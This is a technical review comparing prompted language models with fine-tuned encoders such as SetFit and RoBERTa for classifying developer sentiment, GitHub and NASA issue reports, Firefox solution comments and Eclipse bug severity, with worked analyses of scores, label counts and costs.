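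Fine-tuned encoders also scored higher than prompted models on other data. Alfayez and Binkhonain also used 4,522 sentences about programming interfaces, 69% of them neutral and only 11% negative. A fine-tuned BERT scored 0.82 on these sentences and the best zero-shot method scored 0.58, which counts against imbalance as a reason to prompt. On the Stack Overflow data, Saifullah and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 0.80 and GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning scored 0.71.

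Their attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on those sentences failed, with an accuracy of 13%. The tuned model found none of the neutral sentences, the most common class, and labelled far too many sentences negative. They suggest that the unbalanced data may be the cause, but imbalance normally pushes a classifier towards the common class, so an error in preparing the data seems more likely.

When labeled examples were scarce, prompting did better than fine-tuning. Alfayez and Binkhonain's smallest dataset has 201 chat messages from developers on Gitter, 127 positive and 74 negative. The encoders' macro-F1 ranged from 0.38 to 0.84, and the two worst scored the same as a classifier that labels every message positive. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 1.00 with labels that named emotions, but on only 21 test messages. The same labels gave 0.91 on all 201. The result still supports prompting when there are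 few labeled examples, and these classes are much better balanced than those on Google Play.

The Jira results have a different problem. GPT-4o-mini, like the older open models, seems to have often given answers that were not on the list. It labeled only 54% of the negative sentences correctly but mistook very few for positive, so most of the rest must have received another label. Saifullah and colleagues' macro-F1 of 0.54 is also too low, because they averaged over three classes when Jira has two. The correct average is 0.81, still well below the encoders' 0.96 to 0.98.

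A project can also use a model trained on labels from elsewhere. Alfayez and Binkhonain's most successful zero-shot method used a RoBERTa model already trained on the sentiment of tweets. It made one error on 93 Jira sentences, slightly fewer than the encoders trained on Jira. On GitHub it made at least 154 errors, compared with 42 for a RoBERTa fine-tuned on GitHub comments. Sentiment in tweets evidently resembles sentiment in Jira's emotional sentences more than it resembles what the GitHub annotators labelled as sentiment. *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025) studies the choice of tool more systematically, relating the characteristics of ten datasets to the performance of 14 sentiment tools.

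### How many labels an encoder needs

To define "few", researchers have to train an encoder on increasing numbers of labels until it outperforms the prompted model. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova did this for eight general datasets in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024). They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on anything from ten labels to the full dataset, repeating each experiment 100 times. They usually ran 20 repeats for the prompted models, which included Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

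They report two break-even points. The first is the number of labels at which the encoder's average macro-F1 passes that of the prompted model. The second takes account of variation between runs. It is the smallest number of labels *n* for which

$$\bar F_{\text{encoder}}(n)-s_{\text{encoder}}(n)>\bar F_{\text{prompted}}+s_{\text{prompted}}$$

where *F̄* is the average score and *s* the standard deviation. Suppose a prompted model averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02. An encoder that averages 0.81 with 100 labels has passed the first point. If its standard deviation is 0.05, though, an unlucky run could easily fall below the prompted model. With 300 labels, an average of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.03, it has passed the second point too, since 0.83 is more than 0.82.

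The table gives both break-even points for four of the datasets, using the best model for each method.

| Dataset | To beat prompts without examples | To beat prompts with examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film-review sentiment, two classes | 350, or 900 with variation | 9,000, or 20,000 with variation |
| AG News: four news topics | 40, or 60 with variation | 300, or 800 with variation |
| TREC: six types of question | 30, or 50 with variation | 250, or 600 with variation |
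| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 4,250, or 6,000 with variation | 5,000, or never with variation |

The paper's title gives 100 labels as the break-even point, but this is an average and a poor guide to any single task. Across the eight datasets, the best encoder needed between 30 and 4,250 labels, with a median of 195, to beat the best model prompted without examples. Sentiment took far more labels than news topics did, probably because the prompted models were already good at it. Some of those models may also have seen SST-2 in training, which would raise the break-even point further.

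The figure of 350 labels fits the results on developer comments well. Google Play, the only one of the five datasets with fewer training labels, is also the only one on which prompted models did better. But SST-2 has two classes of nearly equal size, so a project with a rare neutral class may need more labels. Methods designed for small training sets, such as SetFit, aim to reduce the number needed.

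These break-even points also don't account for variation in prompt wording. The repeats changed the data split, the random seed and the choice of examples, but every model received the same wording, which the researchers had refined on Mistral-7B. Vicuna's macro-F1 on the Jira sentences changed by 0.16 between prompts, and a change of that size could move a break-even point by hundreds of labels. A complete comparison would also repeat the experiment with several wordings.

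Fine-tuning still does better in recent studies when there are enough labels. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) compared prompted models with BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, on three-class Turkish sentiment, and the fine-tuned BERTurk models did best overall. Encoders were also cheaper to run in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, where a million requests on the encyclopedia dataset DBPedia cost $7 to $11 with encoders and $463 to $2,702 with prompted commercial models. These figures exclude the cost of labelling the training data.

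Labels are also useful to a project that prefers prompting. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the classifiers from 24 published papers with prompted ones. A prompt alone was good enough on about a quarter of the test sets, mostly for single judgements with plain labels. Where it fell short, the most common reason was that the label's name left out one of the annotators' conventions. Using 500 training labels and a validation set to improve the prompts' questions and calibrate the answers closed most of the gap, and worked about as well as fine-tuning an encoder. Fine-tuning an open language model on the same 500 labels with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, closed almost all of it.

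## Bug or not a bug: issue reports on GitHub and at NASA

Three studies from the University of Bari in Italy compare prompted models with SetFit, a method for training an encoder on a small number of labeled examples. In the first, from 2024, GPT-3.5 was given no training data and did almost as well as SetFit. In the latest, from 2026, SetFit did better than six open models and GPT-4o on issue reports from two NASA projects.

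### GPT-3.5 with no training data

*Leveraging GPT-like LLMs to Automate Issue Labeling* (Colavito, Lanubile and colleagues, 2024) used 400 GitHub issues that annotators had labeled by hand as bugs, features, questions or documentation. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, so they disagreed on a fair number of issues. SetFit was trained on 200 of the issues. The test set was the other 200, minus 13 that the annotators had discarded, mostly because the text was too unclear.

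The prompt for GPT-3.5 defined each label in a few sentences and asked for some reasoning along with the answer. GPT-3.5's macro-F1 averaged 0.81 over ten runs, compared with 0.82 for SetFit. Its micro-F1 was 0.816, compared with SetFit's 0.832, a difference of about three of the 187 issues.

The published results by class swap GPT-3.5's scores for questions and documentation issues, which hides its main weakness, recognising questions. The test set has 47 questions and 32 documentation issues. Weighted by class size, GPT-3.5's recalls as printed give an overall score of 0.828, but they match the reported 0.816 if the two class names are swapped. SetFit's recalls match its overall score as printed. GPT-3.5 therefore recognised only 62% of the questions, compared with SetFit's 83%. It also labelled about 73 issues as bugs when there were 53, so it probably mistook many questions that mention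 an error for bug reports.

The two newer versions of GPT-3.5 did worse when the prompt included labelled issues. With two examples per class, their macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to about 0.70, even though the prompt still defined the labels. But the prompts with examples also asked for the label alone, without reasoning, so the examples may not have caused the drop. The Bari group later cited these results as a reason to test models on NASA's reports without examples.

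### SetFit's two training steps

*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022) describes SetFit. The method starts from a sentence transformer, an encoder already trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and then takes two steps:

1. It adjusts the encoder using pairs of labelled texts. If both have the same label, training moves their vectors closer together, and if the labels differ, it moves them apart.
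2. The adjusted encoder turns each labelled text into a single vector. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, then learns to predict the label from the vector.

For two texts with vectors *u* and *v*, the first step usually minimises

$$\left(\cos(u,v)-t\right)^2$$

where the cosine measures how similar the directions of the two vectors are, and *t* is 1 for a pair with the same label and 0 for a pair with different labels.

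Training on pairs helps the encoder learn more from a few examples by giving it many more comparisons, although the pairs add no information beyond the original labels. Forty bug reports and forty other issues, for example, form 3,160 pairs, about half of them with matching labels.

### Two NASA projects and one prompt

*Benchmarking large language models for automated labeling* (Colavito, Lanubile and Novielli, 2025) widened the comparison to 22 text-generating models and two encoders, using two datasets of GitHub issues from two issue-classification contests. The prompted models did much better on one dataset than on the other. The encoders were more consistent, needed less hardware and reached high scores even with few labeled examples.

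*Issue Classification with LLMs* (Colavito, Lanubile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on software that controls spacecraft. More than 40 projects, including the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, have used the Core Flight System (cFS) framework. F Prime, a newer framework, ran on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity. The task was to separate bugs from other issues, and NASA particularly wanted to miss as few bugs as possible.

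The cFS dataset has 2,724 issues from several related projects, and 30% of them are bugs. The F Prime dataset has 751 issues from a single project, and about half are bugs. The researchers trained SetFit and RoBERTa on 80% of each dataset and tested all the models on the remaining issues, 545 from cFS and 151 from F Prime. To save memory, they stored each weight of the six open text-generating models in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. They did not measure whether this made the labels worse.

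All the text-generating models received the same prompt, which was adapted from the earlier Bari studies and contained no examples. It gave the model the role of an assistant for GitHub issues, defined "bug" and "non-bug", and asked for a JSON object with step-by-step reasoning followed by a label.

| Model | Macro-F1, cFS | Macro-F1, F Prime | cFS bugs found | cFS bug labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
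| SetFit | 0.86 | 0.95 | 83% | 77% |
| RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.93 | 70% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.92 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.91 | 79% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.78 | 0.91 | 79% | 65% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 64% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 53% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 84% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.87 | 84% | 45% |

SetFit's lead on cFS is unlikely to be due to chance. It labelled about 37 more of the 545 reports correctly than Llama-3.1-70B. Even if the two models had no errors in common, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. On F Prime, SetFit led by only seven reports out of 151, which is weaker evidence.

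Colavito and colleagues' conclusion that encoders outperform prompted models on both datasets holds for SetFit but not for RoBERTa. On cFS, RoBERTa scored slightly below GPT-4o and only 0.01 above the two largest open models, even though it was trained on 2,179 labelled reports. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had higher recall for bugs than SetFit on cFS, each finding one or two more.

The small models found those extra bugs but also raised more false alarms. Only 165 of the 545 reports were bugs, but Llama-3.1-8B labelled about 305 as bugs, while SetFit labelled 177. About 165 of Llama's bug labels were false alarms, compared with 40 of SetFit's. Llama's accuracy was 64%, below the 70% that would come from labelling every report a non-bug.

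The researchers did not vary the prompt, so each of these scores reflects one wording. Changing the prompt shifted Vicuna's macro-F1 on Jira sentences by 0.16, twice SetFit's lead over Llama-3.1-70B on cFS. A definition of "bug" closer to NASA's own practice might have removed many of the false alarms, or a different wording might have added more. Later experiments on issue reports vary the prompt.

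### Replies without a label

Some of the low scores come from replies in which the researchers' program found no label. The paper does not report how many there were, but its tables reveal it. Micro-precision is the share of correct labels among the reports that received one, and micro-recall is the share among all reports. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{Micro-recall}}{\text{Micro-precision}}=\frac{\text{correct}/\text{all reports}}{\text{correct}/\text{labelled reports}}=\frac{\text{labelled reports}}{\text{all reports}}$$

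Micro-precision and micro-recall are equal if every report gets a label, as they are for most of the models. On F Prime, Qwen2.5-7B had a micro-precision of 0.89 and a micro-recall of 0.69, so only 78% of its replies (0.69/0.89) contained a usable label.

With just two classes, the precision and recall for each class are enough to work out the actual numbers:

| F Prime reports | Labelled "bug" | Labelled "non-bug" | No usable label |
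|---|---|---|---|
| 75 bugs | 43 | 13 | 19 |
| 76 non-bugs | 0 | 61 | 15 |

Qwen2.5-7B thus mislabelled only 13 reports, but it gave no label to another 34. The labels it gave were right 89% of the time, the same as Mistral-7B's. The unlabelled reports may have been harder than the rest, but the model's macro-F1 of 0.77 still reflects the format of its replies more than its ability to identify bug reports.

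The same model failed to give a usable label for about 100 of the cFS reports. It labeled 81% of the others correctly, matching the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times its size. Mixtral-8x7B failed in the same way on about 5% of the cFS reports and on none of the F Prime reports.

The researchers expected some badly formed JSON, so their program ignored missing brackets and commas. It searched for the word "label" in double quotation marks, followed by a colon, a space and a quoted answer. A reply that used single quotation marks or left out the space would fail, even if its label was clear. The answer format changed the scores in the patent experiment, and here too a less strict program might have recovered some of the answers. A project could also send the failed reports back to the model and ask for the label alone.

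### How many labels SetFit needed

To find out how much labelled data SetFit needs, Colavito and colleagues trained it on F Prime samples of increasing size, from 5 to 250 reports per class. They trained ten models for each size, with different random seeds, and averaged the scores. With fewer than 20 labelled examples, SetFit outscored all the prompted models, and its scores levelled off at around 40 examples.

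The paper gives this second number both as 40 per class and as 40 in total. The researchers increased the number of samples per class, so 40 per class, or 80 reports, is the safer number to plan with. Both are far below 195, the median number of labels that ordinary fine-tuning needed to beat prompts without examples on the eight general datasets of Pecher, Srba and Bielikova.

F Prime is the easier of the two NASA datasets, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment on cFS. They also sampled equal numbers of bugs and non-bugs, which assumes someone has already found 40 bugs. In a project where 30% of issues are bugs, a maintainer would have to label about 133 randomly chosen issues to find 40 bugs.

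Training a model to sort issues into four classes also takes more labelled examples than training it to sort them into two. On the 187 GitHub issues from the 2024 study, SetFit's F1, weighted by class size, was about 0.83 after training on 200 issues. In 2025, De Vito, Starace and colleagues trained SetFit on 600 issues, and its F1 rose to 0.87 (*Advancing LLM-Based Issue Report Classification with Explained Few-Shot Learning*).

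### Run times and costs

The NASA experiments ran on Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) with 64 GB of memory each.

| Models | GPUs | Training on cFS | Labelling 545 cFS reports | Labelling 151 F Prime reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | 1 | 42 min | 2 s | under 1 s |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 12 min | 6 s | 1 s |
| Open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters | 2 | None | 34 to 72 min | 9 to 20 min |
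| Larger open models | 4 | None | 94 to 109 min | 25 to 32 min |

Llama-3.1-70B took about 10 seconds on four GPUs to label each cFS report, or 41 seconds of GPU time. Training SetFit on all 2,179 cFS reports used as much GPU time as labelling about 60 reports with Llama. Once trained, SetFit used almost no GPU time to label reports.

The prompt made each text-generating model write out its reasoning, which probably made the times longer than necessary. At 4 bits per weight, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 35 GB, so they would fit on one of these GPUs. Ten seconds per report is fast enough for a project that receives twenty a day, if it has access to the hardware.

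Renting a model can avoid the hardware problem. De Vito and colleagues estimate that labelling one GitHub issue costs $0.001 to $0.003 with the open model Qwen-2.5-32B at a cloud provider's prices, and $0.005 to $0.010 with GPT-4o, so a thousand issues would cost at most $10. The time people spend labelling training data is likely to be the larger expense for most projects, but neither study measured it.

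*Foundation Models for Automatic Labeling in Software Engineering* (Colavito, 2026) recommends that a new project start with a prompted model and switch to a fine-tuned one as labels accumulate. This fits the NASA results, as long as people check the labels used to train SetFit. If the project trains SetFit on the prompted model's unchecked labels, SetFit will learn that model's mistakes too.

### When people label late or inconsistently

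Every model did worse on cFS than on F Prime. SetFit's macro-F1 was 0.09 lower and Llama-3.1-70B's was 0.13 lower. Llama recognised both bugs and non-bugs less often on cFS. If it had recognised them as reliably as it did on F Prime, its macro-F1 would have been 0.91 even with 30% bugs, so the smaller share of bugs in cFS does not explain the drop.

Colavito and colleagues point to differences in how the two projects assign labels. In F Prime, 91% of issues got their label at creation, and the report's writer chose the label in 98% of cases. In cFS, only 41% got a label immediately, and the rest waited an average of 999 hours, or about six weeks. The report's writer chose the label in 70% of cases, and maintainers or other contributors chose the rest. People who label a report weeks later may have forgotten the context, and people from different projects may differ on what counts as a bug.

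A wrong label in the test data counts against a model that gives the right one. Suppose there are two classes, a model is truly right on a share *a* of the reports, and a share *e* of the test labels is wrong, independently of the model's errors. The measured accuracy is then

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and a perfect model scores only 90%. Random errors in the labels therefore lower every score and narrow the gaps between models.

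Inconsistent labels in the training data can also mislead an encoder, though it can learn consistent habits, such as the annotators' rules for GitHub comments. This may partly explain why SetFit led Llama-3.1-70B by 0.08 on cFS but only 0.04 on F Prime.

The delays are only one possible explanation for the low scores, since cFS also differs from F Prime in its software, contributors and number of projects. Late labels may even be more accurate, because a maintainer who has spent a week tracing a crash knows whether the code was at fault, while the models are given only the original text. In that case, the low scores would mean that the reports contain too little information, and better labelling habits would not raise them. Comparing the scores on cFS issues labelled early and late would have helped to separate these explanations.

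Mislabelled reports are common outside NASA too. Colavito's thesis gives the share as about 33.8%, from a 2013 study by Herzig and colleagues. More recently, De Vito and colleagues listed how many of 800 GitHub issues from the Bari tests had each label before and after people checked them. The totals show that at least 80 issues changed class or turned out to be unclassifiable. The real number is probably higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The documentation class shrank the most, from 200 issues to 139.

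*Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* gives two examples of issues labelled as questions in React, a library for building web pages. One had a title that began with "Bug:" and described a function that did not work. A classifier that labelled it a bug would be marked wrong. The other was a complaint about a bad translation and contained no question.

The NASA researchers checked only the 124 issues that had more than one label, about 4% of the total. Two annotators read the text without seeing the existing labels and agreed well (kappa 0.80 for cFS and 0.90 for F Prime). The researchers kept the projects' own labels for the other issues, so the scores measure how well a model predicts the labels NASA's contributors chose, which don't always match whether the software had a defect.

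### A prompted open model ahead of SetFit

On the GitHub issues from the 2024 study, a better prompt was enough to put an open model in front. De Vito and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-32B on the same test set, against encoders trained on 600 issues. These are the F1 scores, weighted by class size:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 600 training labels | 0.81 |
| SetFit, 600 training labels | 0.87 |
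| Qwen, rules in the prompt | 0.85 |
| Qwen, rules applied to a summary of what the user wants | 0.89 |
| Qwen, 33 examples with explanations | 0.92 |

The rules target the questions GPT-3.5 had missed. Under them, the model should label a report as a question whenever the user asks for help, even if the report also describes an error. The NASA prompt had no similar rule for borderline cases.

The best prompt depended on labelled data. The researchers took 60 labelled issues from the training set, had GPT-4o write a similar issue and an explanation for each, and kept 33 of the results. The prompt's lead over SetFit is about nine issues out of 187, and it might be smaller on new issues because this prompt was the best of several they compared on the test set.

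This prompt's score also depended on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. The score was 0.92 at a temperature of zero, but 0.71 at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Increasing randomness should have kept lowering the score, so a technical fault at the higher settings seems more likely. Qwen's scores stayed between 0.88 and 0.89 with the other method, which first summarises the user's request.

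Long reports are a further problem for encoders, which accept a limited number of tokens. The RoBERTa classifier cuts off each report after 512 tokens. In one report of more than 5,000 tokens, the user describes an error, pastes a long log and then asks whether anyone has a workaround, so the classifier doesn't receive the question. On 48 reports with more than 4,000 tokens, SetFit scored 0.79. Qwen with the 33 examples scored the same when it was given only the first 4,000 tokens, but 0.90 when it first summarised the whole report in pieces.

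De Vito and colleagues also ran newer open models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and still considered Qwen-2.5-32B the best compromise between performance, cost and stability. *LabelMate* uses prompting to derive a list of labels from a project's old issues and then assign them to new ones. Its system reached an average accuracy of 89.84% on 16,500 issues without labelled training data. This figure is not comparable with scores for separating bugs from non-bugs, because the system used 275 labels that it had generated itself.

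### Fine-tuning the text-generating models

Researchers can also fine-tune a text-generating model on labelled issues. *A Study on Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (Heo and Lee, 2025) reports F1 scores of 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4o after this kind of training.

In *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification*, fine-tuning also raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.65 to 0.86 on issues from five projects. The contest's SetFit baseline scored 0.83. However, the prompt required a one-word answer and did not define the labels, so prompting alone could probably score higher than 0.65. Fine-tuning and testing GPT-4o on a larger dataset cost just over $100. The smaller GPT-4o-mini cost less than $10 and scored 0.804, compared with 0.807 for GPT-4o.

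On that larger dataset, the paper reports an F1 of only 0.59 for "DeepSeek R1". The model tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the full R1's answers. Its prompt also differed from GPT-4o's. Heo and Lee reached 0.80 with another Llama model of the same size, so the low score probably reflects the training setup more than a limit of small open models, although the two studies used different issues. The published counts cover only 14,780 of the 15,000 test issues, perhaps because the model gave no permitted label for the other 220.

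## Finding proposed solutions in Firefox discussions: ten prompts against training

In one Firefox issue about the browser's address bar, 13 people wrote 37 comments. Several attempts at a fix failed, nothing happened for nearly a year, and a new developer had to read the thread to find out what the others had tried. *Evaluating Language Model Applications for Identifying Solution-Related Content in Issue Report Discussions* (Saha, Sun and Chaparro, 2025) tests whether a classifier can pick out the comments that discuss solutions. It uses the same comments for prompting and training, so its results show how much the choice of prompt matters compared with training.

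### The comments and the baseline

The comments come from 356 Firefox issues that researchers had labelled by hand for Saha's *Decoding the Issue Resolution Process in Practice via Issue Report Analysis* (2025). A comment counts as a solution if it proposes one, assesses a proposal or describes the code changes that implement it. Comments that review or test a finished patch do not count, although they often use the same words.

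The researchers set aside 50 comments for writing prompts, using 43 to try out wordings and seven as worked examples. Of the remaining 4,867 comments, 788 (16%) discuss a solution. The researchers evaluated the trained models with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the comments into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

All F1 scores for this task are for the "solution" class alone. A classifier that calls every comment a solution has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.162, so

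$$F1=\frac{2\times0.162\times1}{0.162+1}=0.28$$

The paper uses the name Llama-3 for two models, a prompted one with 70 billion parameters and a fine-tuned one with 8 billion. The difference in size should favour prompting.

### Ten prompts

Each prompt asked the model to answer 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. The prompts included zero, four or seven examples. Chain-of-thought prompts ask the model to reason before it answers, and their examples include reasoning. Saha and colleagues tested every version with and without the issue's title and description, and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives F1, with precision and recall in brackets.

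| Prompt | Without the issue description | With the issue description |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.514 (0.406, 0.700) | 0.483 (0.356, 0.753) |
| Four examples | 0.500 (0.377, 0.742) | 0.474 (0.341, 0.779) |
| Seven examples | 0.511 (0.394, 0.729) | 0.476 (0.344, 0.774) |
| Four examples, chain-of-thought | 0.507 (0.390, 0.727) | 0.462 (0.324, 0.800) |
| Seven examples, chain-of-thought | 0.517 (0.414, 0.686) | 0.473 (0.378, 0.632) |

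Scores across the ten prompts span 0.055, and most of that difference comes from the issue description. Within each column, they differ by about 0.02. The best prompt, with seven examples and reasoning, beat the plainest one by 0.003, which is less than the average standard deviation between runs of the same prompt (0.0049). The examples and reasoning therefore had no detectable benefit.

These prompts differ in content, and Saha and colleagues did not test different wordings of the same prompt. Rewording could have a larger effect, as it did for Vicuna on the Jira sentences.

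The comments set aside for writing prompts were also a poor guide to the final scores, because 40% of them were solutions, a higher share than in the test data. The plainest prompt found 70% of the solutions in the test data and wrongly flagged about 20% of the other comments. At those rates, its F1 would be about 0.70 on a set with 40% solutions, compared with 0.51 on the test data. A developer who tests prompts on a small, roughly balanced sample can easily overestimate how well they will perform.

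### Why did the issue description lower the scores?

Adding the description lowered F1 in all five pairs, by 7% on average. When it was added to the plainest prompt, the model found about 42 more solutions but raised about 266 more false alarms, so at least 6% of the comments changed label. Only 2% changed at all over three runs of an unchanged prompt.

Saha and colleagues suspect that the description overloaded the model with information. Their best evidence is that 2,674 of the 146,010 replies were neither 0 nor 1, and all but 12 of these came from prompts with the description. That is 3.6% of the replies to those prompts, too few to explain the whole drop unless they were concentrated in a few prompts. If most of them came from the longest prompt, which had seven examples with reasoning, and were counted as "not a solution", they could explain why recall fell for that prompt but rose for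 the other four with the description.

In the other four prompts, the description seems mainly to have made the model more likely to answer "solution", with little loss in its ability to tell the two kinds of comment apart. Among the prompts without the description, precision fell by about 0.07 for every 0.10 gained in recall, and these four prompts lie within 0.02 of the same trend line.

Research on longer inputs gives mixed support to the overload explanation. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b on olympiad mathematics fell from 73.8% to 63.5% when a long text of mathematical lemmas came before the problem. A passage of Shakespeare lowered it almost as much. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports lower performance even when models could recite the relevant evidence word for word. But in *Understanding LLM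 Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), irrelevant filler that lengthened each text from about 136 to 326 tokens barely changed the results. Many issue descriptions are probably closer to that length, so length alone is unlikely to have caused the drop.

Extra information can also help with one task but not another. *CommitSuite* (2026) added details of the code's structure to prompts about 200 commits, which are recorded sets of code changes. The details helped a model describe what had changed, but slightly lowered the scores of four models that sorted commits into categories.

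Context could still help in finding solutions. Two researchers read 50 of the comments that the best trained models had all misclassified, and attributed 20 of the errors to missing context. "Switching back fixes it", for instance, means little without the comments before it. The trained models were given each comment alone, and the prompts added only the opening description, so no model received the earlier replies.

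### Training on the same comments

The table compares the prompts with the best trained classifiers. The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall, except for the solutions found by RoBERTa and Llama-3-8B, which the paper reports.

| Method | F1 | Solutions found, of 788 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comment labelled a solution | 0.28 | 788 | 4,079 |
| Worst prompt, Llama-3-70B | 0.462 | 630 | 1,315 |
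| Best prompt, Llama-3-70B | 0.517 | 541 | 765 |
| Random forest on weighted word counts | 0.606 | 499 | 360 |
| SVM on Llama-3-70B embeddings | 0.630 | 514 | 328 |
| SVM on GPT embeddings | 0.663 | 552 | 326 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.692 | 561 | 271 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.716 | 660 | 394 |
| Majority vote of the GPT-based SVM, RoBERTa and Llama-3-8B | 0.737 | 611 | 259 |

RoBERTa beat the best prompt by 0.175, more than three times the spread across all ten prompts. Even the weakest of the eight encoder setups scored 0.654. Choosing a different prompt from this set would therefore not have changed the outcome. The best prompt labelled only about 79% of the comments correctly, while answering "not a solution" every time would have been correct for 84%.

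An SVM, or support vector machine, learns a boundary that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. Here its inputs are embeddings, the vectors that a language model produces for each comment. The "GPT" embeddings come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a model built to produce embeddings.

The SVM, a simple classifier trained on Llama-3-70B's embeddings, gives the cleanest comparison because the same model was also prompted. It raised F1 from 0.517 to 0.630, so the embeddings held useful information that prompting did not bring out. Pecher and colleagues found much the same with probes. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used only word counts and also beat every prompt.

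Some of the top scores are slightly inflated. The majority vote was the best of 47 combinations that Saha and colleagues compared on the same comments. It corrected 193 errors that only Llama-3-8B had made, but mislabelled about 107 comments that only Llama-3-8B had labelled correctly. The researchers also split the data by comment, so training and test sets could include comments from the same discussion. A trained model could then benefit from names and phrases specific to one issue, which the prompted model could not learn.

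### Many forms of solution, or a missing rule?

Saha and colleagues argue that developers describe solutions in too many ways for a few examples to cover. The nearly identical scores with zero, four and seven examples are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the researchers used only one pool of seven examples and never tried dozens or hundreds.

With seven of the ten prompts, Llama-3-70B found more solutions than RoBERTa did. This suggests that unfamiliar kinds of solution were not its main difficulty, since it would probably have missed many of them. Its main weakness was false alarms, with at least 765 under the best prompt against RoBERTa's 271. High recall is only partial evidence, because any model can raise it by answering "solution" more often, but the pattern suggests that Llama-3-70B applied too broad a definition of a solution.

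The labelling rules make that mistake easy. "We already null-check for gURLBar, so remove this if condition" is advice on improving the code, but the annotators marked it as a code review. They marked 1,228 passages as code reviews and only 256 as proposed solutions. The trained models also had trouble with this distinction. Remarks about a solution that someone had already implemented were the most common identifiable cause of the false alarms the models shared.

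Telling the model in a few sentences that reviews and tests of a finished patch don't count as proposed solutions might therefore help more than adding examples. Similar rules helped Qwen-2.5-32B separate questions from bugs on GitHub. The researchers could test their explanation against this one by adding the exclusions to one prompt and a hundred varied examples to another, then comparing the false alarms.

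### Fine-tuning a large model or an encoder

Fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a great deal of memory. LoRA avoids this by leaving each original weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> unchanged and training two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, beside it. For an input vector *x*, the adapted layer computes

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where *α* is a scaling constant and *r* is the rank, which sets the size of the added matrices. If *W*<sub>0</sub> has 4,096 rows and columns and *r* is 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one sixty-fourth as many. Saha and colleagues also stored the original weights in 4 bits, yet one configuration still took about three days to train.

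The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B had a higher F1 than RoBERTa but made slightly more errors in total (about 522 against 498). It found 99 more solutions but also gave about 123 more false alarms. This makes it the better choice for a tool that highlights comments for a developer to read. RoBERTa is better for a researcher counting solutions, because it labelled 832 comments as solutions and Llama-3-8B labelled about 1,054, when there were 788.

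Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) found no clear winner either in a newer comparison, *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*. They sorted Eclipse bug reports into four severity levels, from trivial to critical. They trained on 16,000 reports and tested every model on the same 2,000. CodeBERT is an encoder trained on both code and text.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Critical reports found | Time per report on a laptop |
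|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.305 | 16% | 1.37 s |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 0.321 | 13% | 1.54 s |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.518 | 47% | 0.05 s |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.526 | 36% | 1.31 s |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.485 | 69% | 1.35 s |

The difference between fine-tuned Llama and CodeBERT was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to 0.032. Llama took three hours to train and CodeBERT took 23 minutes. Fine-tuned Llama and Qwen made very different errors despite having the same data, prompt and training settings. Qwen found nearly twice as many critical reports as Llama, but only 21% of the minor ones. Each was trained once, so another run might give a different balance.

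The prompted models did worse than every classifier based on word counts, which scored between 0.430 and 0.489. However, their scores may understate what they can do. Kanatov and colleagues recorded a reply as "minor" if it contained none of the four labels. Prompted Llama received 1,276 "minor" labels when only 491 reports were minor, but the researchers did not keep the raw replies, so there is no way to tell how many of those labels came from this rule. Fine-tuning also started from a different version of each model than the one prompted, so the gap is not purely an effect of training.

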